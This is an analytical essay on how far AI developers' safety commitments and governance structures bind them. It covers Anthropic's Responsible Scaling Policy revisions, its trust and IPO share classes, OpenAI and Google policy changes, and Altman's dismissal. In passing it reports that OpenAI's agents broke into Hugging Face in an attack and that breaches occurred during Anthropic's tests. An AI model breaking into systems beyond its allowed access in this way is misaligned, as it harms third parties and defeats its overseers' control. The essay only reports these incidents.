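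Holden Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he recalls that some people thought ASL-3 meant security against technical employees with authorised access to the weights, while others thought it meant something less. He believes the stricter goal was unrealistic in the time available. His account is consistent with a company clearing up an ambiguity, but also with one that discovered late that it would fail its own standard. Anthropic has not published enough about its security that month to show which happened.

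By the four signs, version 2.2 looks like a change made for convenience. Anthropic had not argued for it publicly beforehand, the change only loosened the policy, and nothing replaced the lost protection. No outsider is known to have reviewed it.

The launch itself is better evidence of sincerity. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the company had not established that Opus 4 needed the stricter safeguards, but adopted them because it could no longer rule out the need after the model did clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tests. The safeguards included more than 100 security controls, along with filters that used extra computing power and sometimes blocked harmless requests. A company trying to avoid the safeguards could have declared the model just below the threshold, and few outsiders could have contradicted it.

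### Version 3.0 and the end of the pause commitment

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy, dropping the commitment to pause but keeping its ASL-3 safeguards. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and reserve the right to weaken them if rivals did not match them, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and promises to strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

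The new policy still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving a model that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. It must delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It must also delay if there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, until it matches them. Neither condition holds if one close rival is careless. Anthropic gave that situation as its reason for the rewrite, so the duty to delay probably won't apply often.

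Anthropic (2026) argued that events had undermined the old design. It said that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, that models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, and that slower laboratory trials ended only after newer models had appeared. It also said that governments had done little, and it cited a report by the think tank RAND that called the highest level of security "currently not possible". Futurism reported that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, had told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training.

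Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also argues that the old rule put "distortive pressures" on the company's assessment of risk, because declaring a threshold crossed would have been so damaging. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would cross the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to have the safeguards ready except by pausing, possibly for years. This is a serious objection to harsh automatic penalties, but it also means that the people measuring the danger knew how much an unwelcome result would hurt the company.

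Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the old policy's threshold of fully automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher, but added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept a higher one. The change made little immediate difference to Anthropic's duties, since crossing the old threshold would mainly have required it to argue formally that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own, and it had already published a report on that subject for Opus 4.6. The more demanding duties, such as protecting models from theft by governments, would have come later, and Anthropic wrote that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels".

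The argument about competitors partly predated the rewrite. In 2023 METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, developed the idea of such policies with Karnofsky's help. It advised developers to leave themselves room to continue if reckless rivals did, provided they said openly that their own scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic's 2024 exception for competitors is further evidence that the argument was not new. But in May 2025 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. By his own account, Karnofsky, a senior adviser at the company, had by then been pushing for the change for some months.

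The new policy tightened some requirements. Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering some models it uses only internally, and must try to match a rival's better safeguard if the cost is similar. Version 3.2, two months later, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of those reports. None of these measures requires a pause. Anthropic can conclude in a Risk Report that the danger is high and that it will proceed anyway. The board and the trust must approve that conclusion if it depends heavily on the risks other companies are taking, but the 2023 policy did not accept rivals' models as an excuse at all. Anthropic says the safety targets in its Frontier Safety Roadmap are "not hard commitments".

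Amodei and the board approved the rewrite unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which relays TIME's report. No outsider had to agree to it. Anthropic's changelog itemises the earlier revisions but gives version 3.0 two sentences and a link to the announcement. Williams and Freund had to work out for themselves that the new version had dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the risk categories and removed references to cyber operations. Those changes came five months before Anthropic disclosed the breaches that occurred during its own tests.

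### What the critics wanted

Most critics do not argue that Anthropic should have kept the rule. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and said that Anthropic should never have published it. He objects that people relied on the promise, and Mowshowitz makes the same objection in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them "to a mast". Mowshowitz also quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, rebuking a sceptic who doubted that the policy made clear when the company would pause.

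Anthropic's leaders now reject the standard image of self-binding, in which Odysseus has himself tied to the mast so that he cannot follow the Sirens' song. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member contrasted the new flexibility with tying the company to the mast. Karnofsky says that Anthropic could always revise the policy and that he regarded the first version as a draft, though he accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it was more binding.

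If even hostile critics would have dropped the rule, a sincere company would probably have dropped it too, so the repeal alone is weak evidence of whether the founders meant it in 2023. The promise that Anthropic repeated in May 2025 is more awkward for the company. The repeal is also strong evidence that the rule had little power to bind Anthropic, since the company removed the most burdensome part before it had to be used.

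### OpenAI and Google

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team under Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It pledged the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. The pledge covered only computing power OpenAI had already secured, so if its supply grew tenfold, the team's share would fall to 2% of the total. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never delivered the computing power and had repeatedly turned down requests for it. Leike had just resigned, writing that his team had been struggling for compute, and OpenAI had dissolved the team. OpenAI never publicly revised the promise, so there is no change in wording to examine. If it had learned that the research needed less computing power, it could have announced that.

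Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" applications. That month, The Intercept reported that OpenAI had removed those words. OpenAI kept a ban on using its services to harm people or develop weapons, and said it wanted clearer rules that would allow some national security work. Within days it confirmed that it was working with the Pentagon on cybersecurity tools. The old ban was probably too broad, since it would have covered defensive software. But OpenAI explained the change only after a reporter had found it, and it already had a military project that was hard to reconcile with the old wording.

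Google pledged in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, after employees protested against its work on drone footage for the Pentagon. The pledge had some effect. Later that year Google withdrew from the competition for a $10 billion defence contract, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. In February 2025 it removed the pledge, along with the rest of its list of applications it would not pursue, which also included surveillance that breaks international norms. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika pointed to global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. The new principles refer to human oversight and international law, both of which permit many kinds of weapon.

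In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself an exception like Anthropic's. Its revised Preparedness Framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed and announce the adjustment publicly, and it promised to remain more protective than the rival. The exception makes OpenAI's safeguards depend partly on its least careful competitor, but it does better on the four signs than most of the changes here because OpenAI stated the condition in advance and outsiders can check whether it follows the steps.

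After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, which is the clearest candidate for a tightening. Almost any company would promise new rules after its own agents had broken into another firm, so the announcement is weak evidence. The rewrite will count as a tightening if the new rules forbid something the old ones allowed and OpenAI still follows them once the incident is no longer in the news.

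### The changes side by side

| Date | Change | Nearest binding event | Direction | Stated reason | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI drops its ban on military uses | A Pentagon cybersecurity project, confirmed days later | Looser | Clearer rules, and room for some national security work | Ban on harming people or developing weapons |
| By May 2024 | OpenAI does not deliver the promised 20% of computing power | The team's requests for computing power | Looser in practice | Unclear | None for the pledge |
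| October 2024 | Anthropic, version 2.0 | Safety tests finished three days late | Both | Fixed methods were too rigid | Reports on capabilities and safeguards |
| February 2025 | Google removes its weapons pledge | Competition for defence work | Looser | Global competition over AI | General principles on oversight and law |
| March 2025 | Anthropic, version 2.1 | ASL-3 applied 52 days later | Both | Capabilities do not come in neat levels | Review of thresholds at each upgrade |
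| April 2025 | OpenAI allows adjustment to rivals' releases | None known | Looser | A rival might release a high-risk system | Public notice and other conditions |
| May 2025 | Anthropic, version 2.2 | ASL-3 applied eight days later | Looser | Theft by insiders adds little risk | None |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.0 | A threshold that was getting hard to rule out | Mostly looser | Rivals would not pause | Risk Reports, safety goals, conditional delays |
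| April 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.2 | None known | Tighter | None in the log | Trust may request outside review |
| August 2026 | OpenAI announces a rewrite of its safety rules | The attack on Hugging Face | Possibly tighter | The attack | New rules |

Companies mostly loosened duties that were about to become expensive or that blocked work they wanted to do. Safeguards that were already running mostly survived, as ASL-3 did. In the later rows, companies most often gave competition as the reason, which is hard to test because each company can truthfully point to the others.

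The choice of cases probably makes the record look worse than it is. Williams and Freund count 11 companies besides Anthropic that have adopted similar safety frameworks, and most of these companies' revisions never make the news. Suppose twelve companies each revise their policies three times, and half of the 36 revisions are loosenings. If reporters cover 80% of the loosenings and 10% of the tightenings, they will write about roughly 14 loosenings and two tightenings. Almost 90% of the reported changes would then be loosenings, compared with half of all changes.

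The bias can also run the other way, because some changes are easy to miss. Version 2.2 changed a footnote, and Anthropic's own summary omitted the wider exception for competitors. Companies less open than Anthropic may have made similar changes that nobody noticed. A fair count would cover every version of every company's policy and classify each change before checking what was happening at the company that month.

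### Are safety policies easy to drop?

Cynics predicted that companies would revise their safety policies whenever the rules got in the way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI developers, said after version 3.0 that he had never had faith in Anthropic's policy, according to Mowshowitz. Habryka had opened a prediction market on whether Anthropic's commitments would ever force it to pause, and by April 2026 the odds were close to zero. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compared six ways of governing AI, from court rules on sentencing software to nuclear-style inspection, and rated the laboratories' voluntary commitments the weakest institutional design, though the ratings are one analyst's judgement.

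The reply is that a company has something to lose by breaking a published rule. Karnofsky originally hoped that, even without ironclad promises, a company would work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard it had itself linked to safety. He credits the policy with making Anthropic's models harder to trick into helping with weapons. That work needed researchers to build filters, engineers to run them cheaply, and other staff to handle customer complaints and agree rules with the companies that resell the models. The officer responsible for the policy met regularly with many of these departments.

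Routines like these are hard to abandon by accident, because someone would have to decide to switch the filters off, and many employees would know. California and New York have also begun to require large developers to publish safety frameworks, which makes it harder for a company to drop its framework, though it can still weaken what the framework requires.

Embarrassment works like the hostages that Raub described. It may be enough to protect a filter that uses some extra computing power, but not a pause that could last years and let rivals take the market. A company also faces less embarrassment if it repeals a rule before the rule applies, because it then never breaks the rule. Mowshowitz thinks that admitting the change early was more honest than quietly breaking the rule later, and he is probably right. But because early repeal is less embarrassing, every developer has a reason to look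 for promises that will hurt it and remove them before they apply.

Both sides are therefore partly right. The cynics predicted well what would happen to promises about expensive future action, while the defenders can point to safeguards that changed what a company did every day. Mowshowitz puts more hope in a laboratory that takes a stand now, as Anthropic did against the Pentagon, than in one that promises to take one later.

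## Who held the right to change the rules?

Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause after its chief executive and its board approved the change, and nobody else had to agree. OpenAI could remove its profit cap only once Microsoft had accepted the terms and two attorneys general had chosen not to go to court. The leaders of both companies may have been equally sincere when they made these promises, but OpenAI's leaders had less freedom to change theirs.

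A rule binds a group only if the group and its likely allies do not have enough votes to change it. Suppose the owners of 20 flats, with one vote per flat, ban short lets to tourists, and repealing the ban takes 15 votes. The owners who would make money from tourists hold 11 flats, so they are four votes short. If their relatives own four of the other flats, the two groups can repeal the ban whenever they agree to.

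Someone thinking of buying a flat there would first check the exact wording, since "no tourists" and "no lets under 30 days" forbid different things. She would find out who can change the ban, by what vote, and how many of those votes belong to people who would gain from repeal. She would also ask who can go to court if an owner ignores the ban. If only the building's manager can sue, and the 11 flats choose the manager, the ban can lapse without any vote. Finally, she would ask to read the agreement, because a seller who praises the ban but doesn't share the text may be leaving out a clause that lets the manager grant exceptions.

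Some promises come from people who cannot bind whoever holds the votes. In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, declared that its members were committed to customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as to shareholders. Tallarita and a fellow legal scholar, Lucian Bebchuk, asked the signatories' companies who had approved the decision to sign. In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020) they reported that the board had not approved it at 47 of the 48 companies that replied. Boards normally vote on major changes of direction, so Bebchuk and Tallarita inferred that the chief executives did not expect to change much.

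A kinder explanation is that the chief executives thought their companies already treated everyone well and saw nothing for a board to approve. Either way, the directors could disregard the statement without repealing anything.

### Whom a rule restrains

A founder's special voting shares restrain investors but leave the founder free to drop the mission. Such shares are common. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites the finance professor Jay Ritter's finding that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Founders with no mission beyond making money often ask for this kind of control, so having it is weak evidence that a founder is sincere about a mission.

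A body that can outvote the founders is much rarer than shares that give founders control, and it restrains the people who wrote the rule. Anthropic has both. Its co-founders' Class F share restrains investors, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust's Class T share can also restrain the founders, provided they can't take away the Trust's powers.

### How the 2023 trust could be changed

The trust's lawyers described its terms in public. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, explained that the trustees would at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two, and eventually three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Three combinations of people could make important changes to the trust or its rights:

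- the trustees and the stockholders together;
- the trustees and the directors together, but only until the trustees could elect a majority of the board;
- a supermajority of the stockholders, without the trustees.

The time limit on agreements between trustees and directors makes sense because a trust that had chosen most of the directors would have been on both sides of the bargain. The third combination caused the controversy. Neither the lawyers nor Anthropic said how large the supermajority had to be, beyond a promise that it would grow.

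The newsletter AI Lab Watch, which follows AI companies' safety commitments, found the thresholds for changing the rules in 2024 by requesting Anthropic's charter from the State of Delaware. The table summarises the thresholds quoted in its *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Preferred stock is what investors buy in private funding rounds, and Series A was Anthropic's first large round. The counts exclude the trust's own shares and non-voting preferred stock.

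| Requirement | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Stockholders, voting in separate groups | A majority of the founders' voting common stock, of the Series A stock and of the other voting preferred stock | 75% of the founders' voting common stock, 50% of the Series A stock and 75% of the other voting preferred stock |
| Or stockholders, in a single count | 75% of all votes | 85% of all votes |
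| And the board | 75% of directors | 75% of directors |

Anthropic's charter raised the thresholds one year after a "Final Phase-In Date", defined as the earlier of 24 May 2027 and eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion. AI Lab Watch put the Final Phase-In Date in November 2024, when the trust gained the right to elect three of the five directors. On that reading, the thresholds would rise in November 2025.

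Changing the rules through separate group votes could be much easier than the word "supermajority" suggests. Suppose there were 100 votes, with 40 belonging to the founders, 10 to Series A investors and 50 to later investors. Before November 2025, a change needed a majority of each group, or just over 50 votes in total. Afterwards it needed 30 votes from the founders, 5 from Series A investors and 37.5 from later investors, or 72.5 in total. The threshold for a single count of all votes rose from 75 to 85.

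The example also shows that the founders could block a change. The investors' 60 votes fell short of the 75 needed in the single count, and the group vote always required most of the founders' stock. Investors could overrule the trust against the founders' wishes only if the founders' share of the votes fell to 25% or less, or to 15% or less from November 2025. Fortune (2026) covered a paper that rated Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's except that a supermajority of investors could terminate it, a power the magazine called a "kill switch". That description omits that investors also needed the founders' agreement while the founders' share stayed above those thresholds.

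The board requirement also protected the trust, but only once the trust had filled its seats. On a board of five, 75% means four directors. If the trust had elected three of the five, at least two of those three would have had to vote to weaken the body that elected them. If it had elected only one, the other four could have approved the change alone. The trust had a right to a majority long before it had one. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston notes that Anthropic announced only in April 2026 that the trust's appointees made up a majority.

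### A weak trust or a prudent one?

AI Lab Watch had worried that the trust might be powerless, and the charter eased that worry only slightly. The newsletter found no serious flaw in the charter and thought its protections were consistent with a company trying to give the trust real independence, but it considered the threshold fairly low until November 2025. After that, it wrote, the strength of the protection depended on who owned which kind of stock, information Anthropic had not disclosed.

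It also called Anthropic's public description of the required supermajorities "odd and misleading" if that description referred to the charter. Anthropic had written in 2023 that they "increase as the Trust’s power phases in". Under the charter, the thresholds rose once, a year after the trust had received all its power. During that year the trust could elect a majority of the board while the lower thresholds still applied. Anthropic may have been describing the separate trust agreement, but it had not published that document.

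The unpublished agreement also determines who can enforce the trust. According to Morley and colleagues, it gives this right to the company and to groups of stockholders who have owned enough stock for long enough. Delaware law permits this, and someone has to hold the right because a purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could sue its trustees. But the arrangement works better against overactive trustees than against passive ones, because a company would have little reason to sue trustees who had stopped questioning it, and members of the public could not sue.

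Morley and colleagues defended the stockholder override as "a kind of failsafe against the actions of the Voting Trustees". They also called the trust a modest experiment that needed room for correction. Anthropic added that designers rarely get such a structure right on the first try and that it would need fewer changes as the company gained experience.

The argument about experiments supports letting the trustees and the company repair the design together, but it doesn't explain why stockholders should be able to change the trust against the trustees' wishes. The better argument for that power is that the trustees might be the problem. They appoint their own successors, so a trust that became careless, or that a faction took over, could stay that way. Few investors would put billions of dollars under the control of five people whom nobody else could ever overrule, so a sincere founder who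 needed the money might well accept a failsafe.

The people holding the failsafe had a financial interest in using it, which weakens this defence. If the trust's directors delayed a profitable model for good reasons, the stockholders would lose money and might well conclude that the trustees had erred. Anthropic could have given the decision to someone without shares, such as a court, or required a long delay between the vote and its effect. OpenAI's 2025 commitments to the attorneys general involve such outside officials, but they too can relent. A critic told Fortune that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked them to modify the agreement should its structure hinder a public offering.

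The 2023 terms restrained the founders acting alone and, as long as the founders kept enough votes, the investors acting alone. They gave much less protection against the two groups acting together. That is the more likely danger, because both would gain from releasing a profitable product that the trustees opposed.

### What the public offering changed

Anthropic rewrote its charter again before its shares began trading in November 2026. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days earlier, describes a "novel capital and corporate governance structure" with five classes of stock. The public bought Class A, which has one vote per share. Class N, which has no general vote, went mainly to business partners. Employees other than the co-founders receive Class E, which has no claim on profits and has a vote "only on certain limited matters".

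The founders' single Class F share always carries 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to stockholders generally. If Class A holders have 12 billion votes, the Class F share has 0.501/0.499 times as many, or slightly more than 12 billion, so selling new stock can't dilute its voting power.

Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the share, so any four can direct it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, can't direct it by themselves. Benjamin Mann has no say, though the prospectus acknowledges that people often call him a co-founder. If no four agree, the share generally follows the split among Class A votes.

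Libnanews' *Anthropic* adds that some of the group's decisions need more than a majority. It also reports that if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a further 450-day period begins, after which the company takes the share back for no payment. The founders' control could therefore last about a year and a half after the number of eligible founders fell below three.

Holders of ordinary shares would then elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. According to a Reuters report carried by KSL, the board would have three groups of directors serving three-year terms, so investors could not replace all of their directors in one year.

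The public offering also removed the investors' reserved board seat. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, lists the seats as of October: two for common stockholders, who had chosen the Amodeis, one for holders of voting preferred stock, and four for the trust. The new general vote fills the three seats the trust does not control, and the Class F share alone decides that vote.

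### Counting to four

A majority of the seven-member board is four directors. The trust elects three freely, and founders can choose three more through the general vote. The trust nominates the seventh, but Zinner (2026) notes in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the board's nominating committee must also approve the choice.

The committee's consent can determine whether the trust's appointees hold "a majority of the board." If the committee approves the trust's candidate, the trust's appointees can outvote the founders' by four to three. If it refuses and the seat stays empty, each side has three directors. Under the charter that loops read in October, the chief executive breaks ties, so Amodei's side would prevail. One of the trust's four seats was vacant at that time, so the board was evenly divided.

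Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq usually requires such committees to consist of independent directors, but it exempts a "controlled company", and KSL reports that Anthropic qualifies because the trust has power over Anthropic's board. That power therefore allows a founder to sit on the committee that can reject the trust's fourth director. She can block a candidate if the committee needs unanimity or the founders' allies control it, but not if the trust's directors outnumber her and a majority decides.

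The same committee receives advance notice of new trustees. This is a much weaker right than consent, since the committee can argue against a trustee but cannot refuse her. Existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote for one-year terms, renewable without limit. Zinner reports that one of the trust's five places was vacant when Anthropic filed its prospectus.

The trust can't dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit explains. It would have to appoint directors willing to do it, and they would need four votes. If the trust has only three directors on the board, at least one director whom the founders chose would have to join them.

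### Could the founders and employees overrule the trust?

Mowshowitz draws a stronger conclusion from the prospectus, writing that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely and that "with the employees they can overrule" the trust. If he is right, the arrangement fails the amendment test when founders and staff act together, an important case because they are natural allies.

The founders' 50.1% doesn't give them this power. It applies to matters that go to stockholders generally, while the Class T share votes separately and has its own conditions for amendment, according to Libnanews. In the September 2026 charter, loops found nothing that allowed other shareholders to override the trust, and converting the Class T share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent as well as large majorities of several classes. AI Lab Watch had noticed similar language in the older charter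 but could not reconcile it with the stockholder thresholds.

loops nevertheless presumed that the trust agreement, still unpublished in October, lets a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. Anthropic's filing also provides for the possibility that the Class T share disappears. KSL quotes its aim as to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". The filing adds that directors would still have to follow the provisions on public benefit if someone with no duty to the mission got hold of the share. So Anthropic has planned for the end of the trust's control, and the important detail is who can bring it about.

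The founders control roughly 57% of the general vote, which is the share they would bring to the old thresholds if those still applied and counted the Class F vote. Anthropic has about 18 billion shares. Amazon holds 14.6% of the stock, Google 13.4% and Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund about 5%, all in nonvoting Class N, which leaves at most 12 billion voting shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists the founders' personal holdings of Class A, which add up to 1.7 billion shares including some options, or about 14% of the 12 billion. These add about 7% of the general vote to the 50.1% the founders already hold.

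Everyone else has 43% of the votes, so under these terms no outside coalition could have reached the 75% or 85% needed for the stockholder override without the founders. The founders, with 57%, would have needed another 18 percentage points for the lower threshold, or about two-fifths of everyone else's votes, and 28 points for the higher one, or about two-thirds.

Employees might be able to supply that help through their ordinary shares, depending on how many they own. But Anthropic has also given them Class E stock, which pays nothing and lets them vote only on "limited matters." It would have little reason to create such a class unless some decisions required the employees' agreement, so Mowshowitz's interpretation is plausible. Those matters could also be something else, though, such as changes to the rights of Class E itself.

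The table sets out how the structure works for each group if he is right.

| Group | Directors it can elect | Power to change the trust |
|---|---|---|
| Co-founders | Three of seven | Only with the employees |
| Trustees | Three of seven, plus one with the committee's consent | None alone |
| Employees, through Class E | None | Only with the co-founders |
| Public investors in Class A | None against the founders' wishes | None without the co-founders |
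| Amazon, Google and others in Class N | None | None, except where the law requires a vote |

Employees are in some respects better guardians of a mission than outside investors. Many joined because of it, and they know more about what the company's models can do. But they work for the people who would be asking for their votes, and most presumably own stock that would gain from a profitable release. A sincere safeguard would at least need a secret ballot, so that a worried engineer could vote against the chief executive.

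If Mowshowitz is right, the lawyers' defence of the 2023 failsafe no longer fits. The lawyers said it protected stockholders, who had put in the money but could not control the trustees. Public investors now own stock too, but according to the filing they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a stockholder vote. An override held by founders and staff protects them from the trustees. Anthropic could argue that founders and staff understand the mission best, but the trust exists because a company's insiders can't always be relied on to judge their own conduct.

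Several facts count against the idea that the founders simply wanted power. They gave up the right to elect most of the board, which few founders do. Their share has no claim on profits, follows the public's vote when the founders are divided, and expires when most of them have left. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once the share expires. The trust would at least gain influence, because it would keep its seats while the founders lost their votes. It would also be safer, because the founders could no longer lead a campaign to overrule it.

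On the evidence so far, the trust restrains investors strongly and the founders moderately. Investors can't change it without the founders, and the founders probably can't change it alone. But the founders could still limit it through the seventh seat, the nominating committee and perhaps their own employees, without needing an outsider's agreement.

### The pledges to give away 80%

Lichtenberg reports that each of Anthropic's seven founders has also pledged to give away 80% of their equity in the company. A typical founder's stake of about 240 million shares was worth $20 billion at the offering price of $83, so a typical pledge covers about $16 billion, and all seven together cover roughly $110 billion.

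These pledges are far easier to change than the trust. A founder can revoke one without a vote, a trustee's consent or a change to any document, and no stockholder can sue to enforce it. The main penalty is embarrassment, which would have to be severe to outweigh $16 billion. Until the founders hand over the shares, the pledges are close to cheap talk, even if all seven founders are sincere.

Anthropic made a firmer commitment when it transferred 846.8 million shares, worth about $70 billion at the offering price, to its Public Benefit Fund. However, the cost fell on all its shareholders and the fund still belongs to Anthropic, so how much the gift constrains the company depends on who decides how to spend it.

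The founders have begun to sell their shares. Each sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering and received about $280 million before costs, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B*. That is 1.4% of a typical founder's holding, well within the 20% that the pledges let them keep, and it is almost no evidence of whether they will give away the rest.

If the founders kept the pledges, they would give up money but not control. A founder could give away 98% of his shares and still have a say over the Class F vote, Lichtenberg writes. The seven now own about 9% of the company. If they all gave away 80% of that, they would own less than 2% and still cast more than half of the general vote. They would then lose little personally by delaying a dangerous product, which would make caution easier. They would also lose little by managing the company badly, and the other shareholders could not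 vote them out.

The founders could make the pledges binding by transferring the shares now to a charity that could not return them. The voting structure does not prevent this, since the Class F share would still carry 50.1% of the vote.

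## What happened when someone used the powers

A legal right to decide something doesn't guarantee that the decision will last. OpenAI's nonprofit can dismiss the company's directors, and Anthropic's trust can elect some of Anthropic's, but neither controls the employees, investors and computing suppliers that an AI developer depends on. Employees can resign and take most of the company's expertise with them, investors can refuse to provide the next round of funding, and computing suppliers can favour a competitor. If these groups object strongly enough, the people with the legal power may have to choose between reversing their decision and controlling a company that can no longer operate effectively.

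Suppose a charity runs an orchestra and its trustees dismiss the conductor. Five questions help an outsider understand what happened.

1. Who acted? The trustees did, by five votes to two.
2. Under what right? The charity's rules let a simple majority dismiss any employee.
3. Who resisted? Most of the players did, along with the bank that sponsors the concerts.
4. With what leverage? The players can join another orchestra in the same city, and the bank pays 40% of the costs.
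5. What changed afterwards? The conductor came back within a week, and three trustees resigned.

The charity's rules have not changed, but the trustees' power is weaker because the next trustees know the negative consequences of using it.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board announced that it had dismissed Altman because he was "not consistently candid in his communications" with it. Four of the six directors had voted to dismiss him: Sutskever; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at CSET; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned the same day.

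OpenAI's directors clearly had the right to fire Sam Altman. They owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission, no investor had elected them, and Microsoft had no seat on the board. OpenAI's agreement with investors had advised them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". Reuters reported that some investors were considering a lawsuit, but the board's opponents prevailed without suing.

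Investors and senior staff spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. The board refused, and on Sunday night it hired Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft. By the end of Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join them unless the directors resigned. The signers wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. Sutskever signed the letter too, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

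Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor joined as chair, along with former Treasury secretary Larry Summers.

The staff had a financial reason to support Altman as well as loyalty to him. OpenAI was arranging for employees to sell shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and his dismissal put the sale in doubt. The letter doesn't show how many people signed out of admiration for Altman, to protect the sale, or because their colleagues had.

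Microsoft's offer mattered more than the sale because it changed what the board could achieve by holding out. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computers and had a licence to use its technology, so if the staff had moved, much the same people would have continued much the same work inside an ordinary corporation where the nonprofit had no say. The letter accused the directors of saying that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That might have been true if the work had ended with the company. Once the work could move to Microsoft, even directors who cared only about the mission had good reason to bring Altman back.

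### Did the constraint fail, or did the directors?

Tallarita sees the episode as evidence that the constraint failed. He thinks the board dismissed Altman over safety, and that investors including Microsoft and Thrive Capital showed that the profit motive can overwhelm even a socially minded board. The size of the staff revolt and the share sale support his view.

The alternative explanation is that the directors used a sound power badly. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. According to the summary, the old board had acted within its discretion, but because of a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. It had also acted quickly, without warning important partners or giving Altman a chance to respond. The summary comes from the side that won the dispute, and OpenAI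 did not publish the full report. Toner's later account had a different emphasis. She said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

The two explanations differ on how many employees would have stayed if the board had prepared better. The directors gave staff almost no specific reasons, so employees had to choose between a leader they knew and an accusation they couldn't assess. A detailed statement and a successor whom the staff respected would probably have kept some of them. But neither would have removed the share sale or Microsoft's offer, and the directors needed to keep hundreds of people. The directors probably lost within five days because they prepared poorly, but Microsoft's offer better explains why they could not have waited for staff to calm down.

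Altman's dismissal is good evidence that OpenAI's nonprofit control was legally real. A founder who wanted a constraint only for show would usually avoid a board that could dismiss him, or fill it with friends. Altman had accepted a board with that power, although he may never have expected its members to use it.

The same episode is evidence that the constraint was weak against anyone the staff would follow. The nonprofit's formal powers survived, but Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, and any future director who considers dismissing him will remember that the last dismissal was reversed. In December 2024, the company proposed ending nonprofit control.

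### DeepMind's talks with Google

DeepMind's founders sold their company to Google in 2014 on the condition that an independent ethics board would oversee its most advanced technology, but they never used any governance powers. Google did not publish the board's membership, so outsiders could not tell whether the board ever overruled anyone.

DeepMind's managers then spent years asking Google for a stronger arrangement. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had sought an independent legal structure of the kind nonprofit groups use, because they thought a single company should not control very powerful AI. Google had ended the talks, and DeepMind had told its staff in April.

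Google owned DeepMind and paid for its research and computers, so it could refuse what DeepMind's leaders asked for. They could have resigned, but they would have left behind the laboratory they were trying to protect. Their best chance to demand an enforceable structure was before the sale, when Google still wanted something from them.

The negotiations suggest that the founders meant what they had said in 2014, since they kept raising the subject in private for years with little to gain commercially. The negotiations are much weaker evidence about Google, because a buyer that sincerely accepted oversight but disliked a particular legal design could have behaved the same way as one that had agreed to an ethics board only to complete the purchase.

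### What the attorneys general required

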